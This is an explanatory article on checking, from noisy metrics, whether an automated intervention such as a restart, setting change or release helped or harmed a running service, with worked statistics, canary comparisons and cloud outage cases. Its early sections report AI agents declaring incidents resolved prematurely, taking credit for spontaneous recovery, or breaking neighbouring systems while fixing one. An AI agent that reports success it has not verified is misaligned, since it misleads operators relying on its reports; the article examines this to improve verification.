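# Judging from noisy metrics whether an automated action helped or harmed

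## The decision that follows an automated action

Post-action verification is the practice of checking, after a change to a running computer system, whether to keep the change. Such a change, or intervention, may be a restart, a new setting, an added database index or a new software release. Engineers long made interventions by hand and watched the graphs afterwards. Software agents, programs that choose and carry out operational steps themselves, now make some of them, and then a program often has to check the results as well. Verification is difficult because the evidence consists of metrics, running measurements such as response time or the share of requests that fail, which rise and fall all day whether or not anybody touches the system.

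*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service whose latest release stores objects in memory without limit. Memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to free it, payment calls slow down, the checkout retries them, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further. Suppose an agent detects the high latency (the time a request takes), restarts the service, sees latency drop within minutes and reports the incident as resolved.

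The restart worked in that it emptied the memory, but the faulty release is still running, so the memory immediately starts filling again and the slowdown will probably return. Going back to the previous release would remove the cause. Zhao and colleagues point out that even then, recovery is complete only once the service and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable state.

The restart may also have done nothing. Services often recover by themselves, for instance because automatic retries eventually succeed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that 19.7% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services ended this way, and that these were real incidents, not false alarms. Restarting or rebuilding a component resolved only 3.1%. An agent that restarted something in every incident could have counted roughly one in five as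 its own successes without having contributed to the recovery.

Other explanations are just as ordinary. The lunchtime peak may have passed. An engineer on another team may have added servers in the same five minutes. The agent may have acted at the worst moment of a random spike, after which some improvement was likely anyway (regression to the mean). Latency can even fall because the service is failing, since a service that immediately rejects every request responds very quickly. If the program that collects the measurements has stopped running, the graph may show no trouble. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, warn that an empty error log is no sign of health when the path that fills the log is down.

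The alert that triggered the agent will probably have cleared too, but this is weaker evidence that the action helped than it seems. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied more than 4 million alerts at Huawei Cloud in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*. The monitoring system there clears some alerts automatically once the service returns to normal, whatever caused the recovery. Some alerts also switch on and off repeatedly, usually because their rules are too sensitive to ordinary fluctuation.

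### From alert to verdict

First, a metric crosses a threshold and triggers a monitoring rule. The agent works out a likely cause and picks an intervention. Before carrying it out, a careful agent records the current state of the system and which later readings would count as recovery. Zhao and colleagues want those conditions stated explicitly, with a rollback (a return to the state before the intervention) if the system fails to meet them. The command then runs, followed by the observation window, the period whose data counts towards the verdict. At the end of the window, or earlier if things go badly, a person or a program reaches the verdict by comparing the data with a best guess at what would have happened without the intervention.

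After an automated action, the choices are to keep the change, undo it, or keep watching. Argo Rollouts, a tool for releasing software gradually, continues a release if its analysis succeeds, aborts it if the analysis fails, and pauses it if the result is inconclusive. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018), which describes Google's shared system for judging releases, adds the option of alerting a human.

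Watching the metrics for longer prolongs the harm if the action was harmful, and delays the benefit if it was a good change that hasn't yet reached the rest of the system. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a process that accounts for this by requiring a longer window before a new release goes everywhere, but rolling back soon after a failing check appears.

Some actions can't be undone. An agent can restore a setting or drop an index it added, but it can't reverse a service restart, because the old process and everything in its memory are gone. If a restart makes things worse, the agent in practice has to try something else or call a person.

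### Two ways of being wrong

In cases no longer under observation, the intervention was in fact either harmless or harmful, and the operators either kept it or undid it.

| | Kept | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | Correct | False rollback |
| **Harmful** | False acceptance | Correct |

A false rollback undoes an intervention that did no harm, and a false acceptance keeps one that did. The false rollback rate is the share of harmless interventions that are undone, and the false acceptance rate is the share of harmful interventions that are kept. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes similar aims for software releases, which are to detect bad releases with high confidence and identify good ones without false positives.

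Each rate is calculated within one row of the table, so both can be low even when most rollbacks are mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 interventions are harmful, and the checking procedure has a false rollback rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 10%. It undoes 18 of the 20 harmful interventions and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 49 of the 67 rollbacks, nearly three in four, are mistakes.

The engineers who receive those 67 rollbacks will notice the false alarms. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), an account of the system that monitors releases across Microsoft's Azure cloud, reports that false alarms stop harmless releases, make developers investigate problems that don't exist, and eventually lead them to distrust the monitoring. A false acceptance does more direct damage, because a bad release that passes its first check goes on to more machines. With the same data, making the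 procedure less sensitive reduces false rollbacks but increases false acceptances, so reducing both requires more or better data.

### A finished command is not a recovered service

The agent at the payment service also had evidence that its restart command finished without an error. This means only that the platform accepted the request and, at best, started a new process. The process still has to load its data, reconnect to its database, work through the requests that piled up, and keep handling requests when the next burst of traffic arrives.

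Some agents stop partway along this chain. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents broken copies of realistic business applications to repair. Some agents applied the whole correct fix but declared success while a backlog was still draining or a restart was still in progress. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task based on a real incident at a university computing center, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a central registry of trusted machines. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without checking the cryptographic keys behind it, while the outdated registry entry was still in place.

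Du and colleagues recommend recording the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorized execution and the verified recovery separately, so that nobody can mistake execution for recovery. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) tested self-repairing networked devices with recovery commands that ran successfully but were designed to achieve little or nothing. Removing the check on results raised the share of accepted recoveries that were false from 1.1% to 7.4%.

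### Releases and repairs

After a release, or any other change to a working system, the main question is whether the change did harm. Readings from before the change serve as a healthy baseline. Because the old version works, reverting to it when the evidence is unclear usually does little more than delay the change. Whether the new version brings the benefit its developers hoped for can be assessed later.

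A repair made during an incident has to be judged differently. The readings just before it come from a broken system, so almost any later readings look good by comparison. Undoing the repair may bring the original fault back. Checking for harm is also not enough, because the repair was supposed to help. A useless restart belongs in the harmless row of the table, so keeping it is not a false acceptance, but it can be a serious mistake if everybody stops looking for the real fault.

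A repair can also help and harm at once. *InfraBench* reports that in the registry task, other agents fixed the trust problem but made a neighboring server unreachable, so end-to-end data fetches still failed. Judging a repair therefore requires testing whether the bad metric improved and whether the metrics that were fine got noticeably worse.

Rolling back a release to end an incident is also a repair, and the agent has to check the result as it would after any other repair. Rollbacks resolved 15.2% of the incidents in the Microsoft study.

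### Why the metrics move anyway

Some of the movement is sampling variation. If 1% of requests fail in the long run, a batch of 1,000 will contain ten failures on average, but six or fourteen would not be unusual. The variation is larger relative to the average in smaller batches, which is a problem when only a small part of the traffic has received the change.

Daily and weekly cycles can also make a harmless change look harmful, or hide real harm. Li and colleagues describe a customer who creates many virtual machines on weekdays, so failed requests rise during the week and fall at the weekend with no release involved. A change made on Sunday night would look harmful by Monday noon. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of 30 incidents, includes a database change that looked fine until the daily peak, when the database could not keep up with the transactions and other parts of the service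 had problems. Anyone who stopped watching the metrics before the peak would have missed the failure.

Successive readings also depend on one another. If latency is high at 10:00, it is probably still high at 10:01, because the same queue of requests is still waiting. Sixty readings taken a minute apart can therefore contain far less information than sixty unrelated ones, and treating them as unrelated will understate the uncertainty.

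Background faults can also make an action look harmful. Azure's engineers saw containers (isolated packages in which programs run) failing on more than 200 clusters of machines after an operating-system update. The containers had also been failing before the update, and the cause turned out to be defective firmware. Anyone who counted only the later failures would have blamed the update. Waiting longer does not necessarily solve the problem. In another case from Li and colleagues, a real fault appeared gradually, more than 32 hours after a deployment, with no obvious spike. Azure had over 300 deployments a day at the time, so by then many others could have been the cause.

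### The statistics in one example

Statistical tests estimate how much a metric could move by chance alone. Suppose a service has failed 1% of its requests since measurement began. An agent changes a setting, and 18 of the next 1,000 requests fail, compared with a typical 10.

The null hypothesis is that the setting made no difference and the true failure rate is still 1%. The p-value, here about 1.4%, is the probability of a result at least this bad if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the setting is harmless, which also depends on how often such changes do harm.

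Suppose the operators had decided beforehand to undo the change if 16 or more of the 1,000 requests failed. If the true failure rate is still 1%, that happens just under 5% of the time, which is the rule's false rollback rate for changes that make no difference. Statistical power is the probability that the rule catches harm of a particular size. If the setting doubled the failure rate to 2%, the rule would catch it about 85% of the time, for a false acceptance rate of about 15%. If the setting raised the rate only to 1.3%, the rule would catch it less than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 requests and a threshold that still keeps false rollbacks below 5%, the chance of catching the rise to 1.3% is above 85%. So "no significant difference" after a brief check on little traffic is weak evidence that a change is safe.

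A confidence interval is a range of true failure rates that fit the data reasonably well. For 18 failures in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%. The 95% means that intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. The interval is often more useful than the p-value because it shows how large the harm might be. The rule above would undo this change. But if the operators had agreed in advance to tolerate a failure rate of up to 1.5%, the interval would include both tolerable and intolerable rates, and it might be sensible to keep watching.

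These figures assume that the operators look once, after a number of requests they chose beforehand, and that requests fail independently. Real failures tend to come in bursts. If one network timeout causes nine requests to fail, 18 failures may come from just two timeouts, which could happen in any ordinary hour.

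## Fixing in advance what counts as harm and how often the verdict may be wrong

In the example of the 18 failed requests, the verdict depended on a tolerance that the operators had agreed on before they saw any data. A running service produces many metrics, and after almost any intervention some will look better and others worse. Anyone who chooses the deciding metric afterwards, including an agent reporting on its own repair, can support whichever verdict they like.

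Spotify limits this freedom in its experiments with a written rule that fixes in advance which decision follows from every possible combination of results. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe the rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Success metrics should improve, while guardrail metrics may get worse, but only within a margin agreed in advance. Deterioration metrics block a release if they get significantly worse, and quality metrics show whether the experiment itself went wrong, for example because one group received more traffic than planned. At Spotify, every success and guardrail metric is also a deterioration metric, because a metric that should rise may fall.

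The same sorting works for an agent's interventions. For the restart of the payment service, the success metric might be the latency of payment calls. The share of failed payments would then be a guardrail, because a service that rejected every payment would also respond quickly. A routine software release often has no success metric, because the team only wants to know that nothing broke.

### Metrics that reflect what users experience

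The easiest metrics to collect usually describe a single component. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) show in *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* that such local metrics can be badly misleading. They describe automatic repairs at a large cloud company they call ProviderX. When a network link there started losing packets (the small units in which networks carry data), the automation switched the link off if at least half of the uplinks on the same switch were healthy. Uplinks connect a switch to the core of the network. The rule did not account for how much traffic the remaining links would have to carry.

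In one simulation, a link lost about one packet in 100,000. Switching it off cut the speed of the slowest connections (the 1st percentile) from about 15 megabits per second to 3.6, because the diverted traffic congested other links. If the link had been losing one packet in 100, switching it off might have been right. In either case, the repair would have looked successful to a check on that link's losses, because a link that is switched off loses no packets.

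Namyar and colleagues built a system called SWARM, which estimates how each possible repair would affect connection speeds and completion times across the whole datacenter. In tests of the most common type of failure, SWARM chose to do nothing in more than 35% of cases.

A local check also contributed to an outage of about five hours in Azure's West US region in July 2026. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) discusses Microsoft's review of the outage. Azure had started to repair one optical device, but a software defect extended the repair to every optical device carrying traffic out of a datacenter. A safety check tested each device separately and passed the operation, but isolating all the devices together cut the datacenter off. The physical links and routing connections still looked healthy, so engineers did not at first connect the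 outage with the repair.

Something similar happened that September, when Azure was updating network gateways. These gateways work in redundant groups, so one can carry the traffic while another restarts. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the platform marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routes. The update then moved on to the next gateway in the group, and some customers temporarily lost their connections.

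User-facing metrics need careful definitions too. An HTTP 400 response normally means the customer sent a faulty request, so Azure's monitoring treated these responses as customers' mistakes. In March 2026, an incompatible setting made the GPT-5.2 model's servers reject requests with the same code. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that this gap in monitoring delayed detection. A valid request that the service rejects is a failure for the customer, whatever the response code.

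The closer a metric is to what people ultimately care about, the slower it tends to be. Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes a program to improve how customers felt about the reliability of its messaging service. Slack had no direct measure of that feeling that its engineers could use, so it counted hours of customer impact from serious incidents triggered by its own changes. The effects of individual projects took three to six months to show up fully. That delay is acceptable when judging a year of engineering work, but not when judging a setting that an agent changed ten minutes ago. Failed requests or page wait times are more practical, as long as somebody occasionally checks that they still match what customers complain about. Averages can hide harm, however. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) points out that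 the average wait for a Netflix title to start can stay the same while the longest waits get worse.

Component metrics are still worth collecting because they can give early warning of a failure and help explain it once it shows up in the user-facing metrics.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The less data there is, the easier it is to pass a check for whether any of the chosen guardrails got significantly worse, as with the rule that usually missed a rise from 1% to 1.3%.

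Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a cheaper or safer treatment is about as good as the standard one. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, identified seven articles that tested for a difference, found no significant one, and claimed that one treatment was no worse than the other, although such a result shows only that the study did not detect a difference.

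A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that the intervention did unacceptable harm, and the operators keep the intervention only if the data rule that out. If D is the true failure rate with the intervention minus the true rate without it, and M is the margin, the hypotheses are:

Null hypothesis: D ≥ M

Alternative: D < M

The simplest way to run the test is with a 95% confidence interval for D. The operators keep the intervention if the upper end of the interval is below the margin:

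d + 1.96 × SE < M

Here d is the observed difference, and SE is its standard error, which measures how much d would vary by chance. For two separate groups with failure rates p₁ and p₀ and n requests each, SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n). If the lower end of the interval, d − 1.96 × SE, is above the margin, the operators undo the intervention. If the interval contains the margin, they keep watching.

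Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points, and the operators compare servers that received a new setting with an equal number that did not:

| Requests per group | Failures without the setting | Failures with it | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 210 | −0.15 to +0.25 | Keep |
| 20,000 | 200 | 400 | +0.76 to +1.24 | Undo |
| 2,000 | 20 | 24 | −0.45 to +0.85 | Keep watching |

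For the last interval, the true increase could easily be 0.8 points, well beyond the margin. But the interval contains zero, so an ordinary test would show no significant difference, and a program that relied on that test alone would keep the setting.

Suppose the operators keep watching until each group has 200,000 requests, and the difference stays at 0.2 points. The interval shrinks to between 0.14 and 0.26. The setting almost certainly does harm, but the harm is almost certainly tolerable. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes the same result for medical treatments, where a drug can be definitely worse than the standard and still count as non-inferior. The formula above would keep the setting, but Spotify's full rule would reject it because that rule also blocks any change that makes a metric significantly worse. Keeping the setting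 seems reasonable if it closes a security hole or saves a lot of money, but there is little reason to accept even a small loss if it brings no benefit.

Because its hypotheses are reversed, the non-inferiority test limits false acceptances instead of the false rollbacks that an ordinary test limits. An intervention that worsens the failure rate by exactly the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing, and a more harmful one has a smaller chance. The risk of holding back a harmless intervention depends on the amount of data.

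That amount can be considerable. For a service with a failure rate p of 1%, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / M²

where 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance that an intervention with no effect passes. A margin of 0.5 points requires about 6,200 requests per group, and halving the margin requires four times as many. Failures that come in bursts push the numbers up further.

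Drug regulators do not allow a margin to be made wide just so that the test finishes quickly. The European Medicines Agency, in a guideline that a 2025 draft is meant to replace, requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no single rule covers every situation. Operators of a computer service can likewise start from how much worse the service could get before it mattered to users or the business, and then work out how long the test must run. If that is longer than anyone is prepared to wait, they at least know that a quick check cannot give them the assurance they wanted.

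Harm within the margin can also add up. Ten releases that each raise the failure rate by 0.2 points would each pass with enough data, but together they would raise it from 1% to 3%. Lindon and colleagues report that Netflix worries about small regressions accumulating like this. An agent that makes dozens of changes a week could accumulate them much faster than a human team, so it makes sense to periodically compare the service with a fixed limit or a much older version, as well as with the version just before the latest change.

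### Many metrics, one verdict

Suppose a program checks 20 guardrail metrics and undoes an intervention if any of them gets significantly worse at the 5% level. If the metrics are independent and the intervention changes nothing, the chance that none of the 20 tests gives a false alarm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The program therefore has about a 64% chance of undoing a harmless intervention.

Metrics from one service often move together, which makes at least one false alarm less likely. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) simulated eight metrics with no true effect. At least one test raised a false alarm 34% of the time when the metrics were independent, but only about 9% when they were very strongly correlated.

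The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each one has to reach the 0.25% level before it triggers a rollback, and the overall false alarm rate stays at or below 5% however the metrics are related. The correction also makes real harm harder to detect. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, the operators would need 21 failures rather than 16 to undo the change, and their chance of catching a doubling of the failure rate would fall from about 85% to about 44%.

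Other corrections are less strict. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with a slightly easier threshold, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged metrics. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on up to 5%. It then flags every metric up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold.

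For a program that rolls back when any one metric is bad, these refinements usually achieve little. Holm's method flags at least one metric only when Bonferroni does, because both use the same threshold for the smallest p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg can flag a metric when Bonferroni flags none. When all eight metrics in Schultzberg's simulation were independent and had a moderate true effect, Benjamini–Hochberg detected at least one of them 83% of the time, against 78% for Bonferroni. When only one metric had changed, the advantage was less than one percentage point. Many faults affect several metrics, so the gain may sometimes be worthwhile, but an engineer who receives the list of flagged metrics should expect some of them to be false positives.

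Deciding to keep an intervention involves a different calculation, because every guardrail has to pass its non-inferiority test. A harmful intervention is kept only if the metric it damaged passes by mistake, and adding more guardrails cannot make that more likely. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that guardrails therefore need no such correction. Success metrics do need one if an improvement in any one of them is enough to keep the intervention. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, each success metric should be tested at 5% divided by two, or 2.5%. Dividing by all twelve metrics would give 0.4% and make real improvements much harder to detect.

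Guardrails cause the opposite problem, since a harmless change can easily fail one of them. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it will pass all ten just under 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising that to at least 80% requires a 98% chance of passing each guardrail. In the example with a margin of 0.5 points, this increases the number of requests needed per group from about 6,200 to about 12,800.

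So a program that can both keep and undo interventions needs two sets of thresholds. To undo an intervention, it should correct for multiple testing across all the metrics that could trigger a rollback, as Schultzberg recommends for aborting experiments. To keep one, it can test each guardrail at the ordinary significance level but needs enough data for all of them to pass. If the results meet neither set of thresholds, it continues monitoring.

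Schultzberg also applied the corrections to 1,296 real Spotify experiments, correcting for success metrics only. Without correction, 32.3% of the comparisons met the conditions for release, compared with 23.1% under Bonferroni, 27.7% under Holm and 28.0% under Benjamini–Hochberg. These figures can't show which method is best, because nobody knows how many of the extra releases were real improvements. Spotify's platform supports only Bonferroni, mainly because it gives a usable confidence interval for every metric, which teams that work with margins need. Dropping metrics that nobody would act on may help more than switching to a more sophisticated correction.

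### Base rates

In the earlier example of 1,000 interventions, 20 of them harmful, only 18 of the 67 rollbacks, or 27%, were right. The general formula is

share of rollbacks that are right = hc / [hc + (1 − h)f]

where h is the share of interventions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful ones that the procedure catches, and f is the false rollback rate. With h at 2%, f would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% before even half of the rollbacks were right. If 20% of the interventions were harmful, the original procedure would be right in 82% of its rollbacks without any improvement to the test.

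Only 2 of the 933 interventions that the procedure keeps are harmful, about one in 470, compared with one in 50 before the check. But most interventions were harmless to begin with, so a program that never undid anything would give the right verdict 98% of the time, while this procedure does so 94.9% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare verification methods when harm is rare.

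The base rate has to come from records of similar interventions, as the share of them that caused harm. This is easily confused with the share of incidents that interventions caused. Slack found that its own changes triggered 73% of its customer-facing incidents, but a company that makes thousands of changes a month could have the same figure even if far fewer than 1% of its changes caused harm.

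Product experiments show a milder version of the same effect. Berman and Van den Bulte, cited by Schultzberg, analyzed nearly 5,000 effects from experiments on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. They estimated that about 70% of the effects were really zero, and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. This share of false results is much lower than in the example above because true effects were far more common on Optimizely than harmful interventions are in that example.

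Repeating the test on fresh data before acting can reduce mistaken rollbacks. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the second test confirms about 16 of the 18 harmful interventions and only two or three of the 49 harmless ones, so about 87% of the rollbacks are right. However, the procedure now misses nearly four harmful interventions instead of two, and the ones it catches run for longer. The errors may also not be independent, because if the morning rush caused the first alarm, it may well cause the second.

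### How likely harm must be before undoing

Whether a 27% chance of being right justifies a rollback depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the intervention is harmful. Let C_FR be the cost of a false rollback and C_FA the cost of a false acceptance. Undoing the intervention is a mistake only if it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FR. Keeping it is a mistake only if it was harmful, at an expected cost of p × C_FA. Undoing is cheaper when

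p × C_FA > (1 − p) × C_FR

which rearranges to

p > C_FR / (C_FR + C_FA)

If a false acceptance is 20 times as bad as a false rollback, operators should undo an intervention when the probability that it did harm exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. The probability after an alarm is 27%, so they should undo the intervention even though most of these rollbacks will be false. If each false rollback counts as one unit of loss, the 49 false rollbacks and two false acceptances add up to 89 units, compared with 400 if the operators never undid anything.

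Repeating the test would bring the 89 units down to about 78, not counting the damage that harmful interventions do during the wait for the second result. If that damage exceeds about two-thirds of a unit for each harmful intervention that the procedure eventually undoes, acting on the first alarm gives a lower total.

The same alarm can justify different verdicts on different interventions. Suppose records show that only 0.2% of setting changes of a certain kind are harmful. After an alarm from the same test, the probability of harm is about 3.5%, below the 4.8% threshold. It would be better to keep the change and collect more data, unless the alarm was extreme enough to be stronger evidence than an ordinary one.

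Nobody knows exactly how much harm a false rollback or a false acceptance does, but rough figures are often enough. A false rollback loses some of the engineers' trust in the system, which is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear as an expense. The harm from a false acceptance depends on how many users the change affects, how badly, and how long somebody would take to notice by other means. Slack's customers described interruptions of less than about ten minutes as a "blip" and longer ones as more disruptive, so Slack aimed to detect and fix bad releases automatically within ten minutes. Its hours of customer impact fell by 90% from the worst quarter in early 2024 to January 2025. The improvement was dramatic once Slack introduced automatic rollbacks, but it was running many other reliability projects at the same time.

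For Spotify's experiments, Schultzberg mainly worries about releasing a feature that does nothing, which wastes a team's effort, and therefore favors strict control of false positives. In operations, a false positive usually means undoing a change that was fine, which often takes little effort. The 5% significance level used in product testing is therefore not necessarily right for operations.

### When a rollback is risky or impossible

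An incident can raise or lower the threshold for undoing an action. If users are getting errors and the suspected cause is a release from an hour ago, every minute of delay adds to the harm from keeping it, so the threshold falls. If the action is a repair, undoing one that works could bring the whole outage back. A false rollback might then do as much damage as a false acceptance, which would raise the threshold from 4.8% to 50%.

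The calculation so far assumes that a rollback works and does no damage of its own. In February 2026 an automatic security fix at Azure wrongly blocked access to storage that virtual machines needed when starting up. Engineers identified the fault, tested the rollback and restored access region by region. But many blocked operations then resumed at once, and together with automatic retries they overloaded the service Azure resources use to authenticate. The original fault lasted about six and a half hours. Undoing the fix was clearly the right decision, but the overload that followed lasted another six hours in two large regions.

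Some rollbacks fail because they depend on whatever the intervention broke. In the West US outage of July 2026, the automatic rollback system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but it needed the network connection that the repair had cut. According to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage*, engineers started a rollback at 17:45, three hours after the outage began, and finished at 18:26.

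The healthy version may also no longer exist. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes an October 2025 outage of the service that carries web traffic for many of Azure's customers. A faulty configuration passed every health check because the crash came later, in a background cleanup task. By then the system had saved it as the "last known good" copy for automatic rollback. Reloading the crashed servers took about four and a half hours.

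The cost rule can include these risks. Let R be the expected cost of damage from the rollback itself, and s the probability that the rollback really removes the harm. Undoing the intervention is then cheaper when

p > (C_FR + R) / (C_FR + s × C_FA)

With the same losses as before, 1 and 20, a rollback that works 80% of the time and causes 2 units of damage on average raises the threshold from 4.8% to about 18%. Operators should still roll back an intervention with a 27% probability of harm. If the expected damage is 5 units, the threshold is about 35%, and they should leave the same intervention in place while they gather more evidence or look for a safer way to reverse it.

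Starting small can limit the risk of a rollback. On 1 October 2026, Azure's engineers undid a change that had slowed its network control systems. They began in one region, checked the result and then continued, finishing the whole rollback in an hour. How long a rollback takes depends on the system. In March, Azure rolled back the faulty GPT-5.2 update because it expected that to be quicker than writing a fix, but the rollback took nearly 15 hours. Slack found that engineers hesitated to use unfamiliar rollback tools during incidents, and it recommends using the tools regularly to make them routine.

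A repair can become worth undoing when conditions change. In another simulation by Namyar and colleagues, a cable break reduced the network's capacity after the automation had already switched off a slightly faulty link. Switching off the newly congested link as well left the slowest connections at about 3.2 megabits per second, while bringing the faulty link back gave them 14.2 megabits per second.

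A restart or a deletion without a backup can't be rolled back, so the expected loss has to be calculated before the action. With a 2% chance of a 20-unit harm, the expected loss is 0.4 units per action. For reversible actions under the procedure above, it was 89 units per 1,000 actions, or about 0.09 each. An irreversible action therefore needs more than four times as much expected benefit to be worth taking. An agent can sometimes reduce the risk by restarting one copy of a service and using its metrics to decide whether to restart the others, although the first restart can't be undone.

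## Comparing a canary with an unchanged control group

A canary is a small part of a system that receives a change first, such as one copy of a service that an agent restarts before the others. The other copies can serve as a control group, a comparable part of the system that runs unchanged over the same period.

Suppose a new setting adds 0.2 percentage points to a service's failure rate of 1%. In the same half hour, an outside payment provider slows down, which adds another 0.5 points on every server. Servers with the setting now fail 1.7% of their requests, and the control servers, which don't have it, fail 1.5%. Comparing 1.7% with the earlier 1% would overstate the setting's effect as 0.7 points. Subtracting the control's 1.5% gives the correct 0.2 points, even if the agent doesn't know about the provider's slowdown, because the slowdown raises both figures equally.

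Subtracting the control group's metric from the canary's removes a disturbance exactly only if the disturbance adds the same amount to both groups. Effects on latency are often proportional instead. A change that makes every request 10% slower adds 10 milliseconds at night, when a request takes 100 milliseconds, and 30 at the daily peak, when it takes 300. In such cases, the ratio of canary latency to control latency is steadier than the difference.

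*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic health checks that every code and configuration change at Meta has to pass. A check can use a fixed limit or a comparison with unchanged servers. Comparisons are better at finding gradual or traffic-dependent harm, because daily cycles and traffic spikes don't trigger false alarms. Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. It warned teams whose checks lacked a control group, but it also improved the default checks and let teams test new ones on past data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from control groups.

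### Making the groups comparable

Suppose 2% of requests from phones fail, compared with 0.5% of requests from desktop computers. If phones send 60% of the canary's requests but only 20% of the control's, 1.4% of the canary's requests will fail and 0.8% of the control's, even if the change does nothing. Such a difference in traffic can easily arise if the canary goes first to one country or to the company's own employees.

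Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the canary and control groups. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) defines a canary test as a controlled experiment that assigns users at random to the current software or the new release. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but statistical tests allow for that.

Assigning each request at random is simpler, but the same person may reach both versions. In an example from Google, the canary's response to a client's first request changes the client's second request, which goes to the control. Netflix avoids this by assigning whole devices, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). There are fewer devices than requests, however, so chance differences matter more. Netflix reduces them with regression adjustment, which removes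 the part of a metric that can be predicted from other known facts about each device. In a test of a release that made titles start faster, the adjustment clearly shortened the time to a result.

The servers have to be comparable too. A newly started server has an empty cache (its store of recently used data), so it fetches more from the database and responds more slowly. A good release would look slow compared with servers that have been running for a week. Its memory use would also look low, which could hide a leak. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* therefore recommends starting a second group of new servers, called the baseline, on the old version. The baseline should start at the same time as the canary, be the same size and receive the same type and amount of traffic. Pinterest (2019) also starts fresh canary and control clusters, and lets both settle before the analysis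 begins.

If the intervention is a restart, newly started servers don't work as a control, because they have just started too. The control has to be servers that kept running, and the comparison should wait until the restarted server has filled its cache.

Other differences between machines can matter as much as cache age. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that tests changes before release by replaying recorded requests. It matches the two sides by processor family, operating system, region and several other characteristics, and sends the same requests to both. Meta also regularly runs A/A tests, in which both sides have the same version. These are a good way to check whether a comparison is fair. If a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate flags 15% of A/A comparisons, either the groups differ or the test underestimates the noise.

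A metric can also include data from before the canary started. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged by errors per hour. Errors from an unrelated event before the release still count towards the hourly figure and can make the canary fail.

### How Kayenta reaches a verdict

Kayenta is an open-source tool from Google and Netflix that compares a canary with a baseline. It works with Spinnaker, a platform for releasing software. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes a typical setup in which the canary and the baseline have three new servers each, and the canary receives perhaps 1% of the traffic. The existing production servers stay as they are.

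For each metric, Kayenta collects one series of readings from the canary and one from the control group. Its default judge then compares the two series, following the steps in Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*.

By default, the judge drops missing readings. Users can have it replace them with zeros instead, which makes sense for an error counter that reports only when there are errors. But a canary that crashed and stopped reporting would then also appear to have no errors. For metrics that should always have data, users can keep the default and add a setting that counts missing data as a failure.

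**Outliers.** Users can also have the judge remove extreme readings. It takes the range that contains the middle half of the readings and extends it by three times its width in both directions. If necessary, it extends the range further to reach the 1st and 99th percentiles, then removes the readings outside it. This removes at most about 1% of the readings from each end. Even that may be too many for latency, because a few requests that hang for a minute may be the harm that the release caused.

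The judge uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every canary reading with every baseline reading and counts how often the canary's is higher. Suppose the baseline's latency readings are 100, 105 and 115 milliseconds, and the canary's are 110, 120 and 130. The canary's reading is higher in eight of the nine pairs. If the versions were equally fast, all 20 ways of dividing the six readings into two groups of three would be equally likely. In two of them, the canary's reading would be higher in at least eight pairs, so the one-sided p-value is 10%. Three readings on each side are too few to conclude much.

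A rank test uses only the order of the readings, so one extremely high value can't skew the result as it can skew an average. The readings also don't have to follow a bell curve. But the test can miss rare but severe harm. If 3 of the canary's 60 readings are a hundred times too high and the rest are normal, the ranks hardly change.

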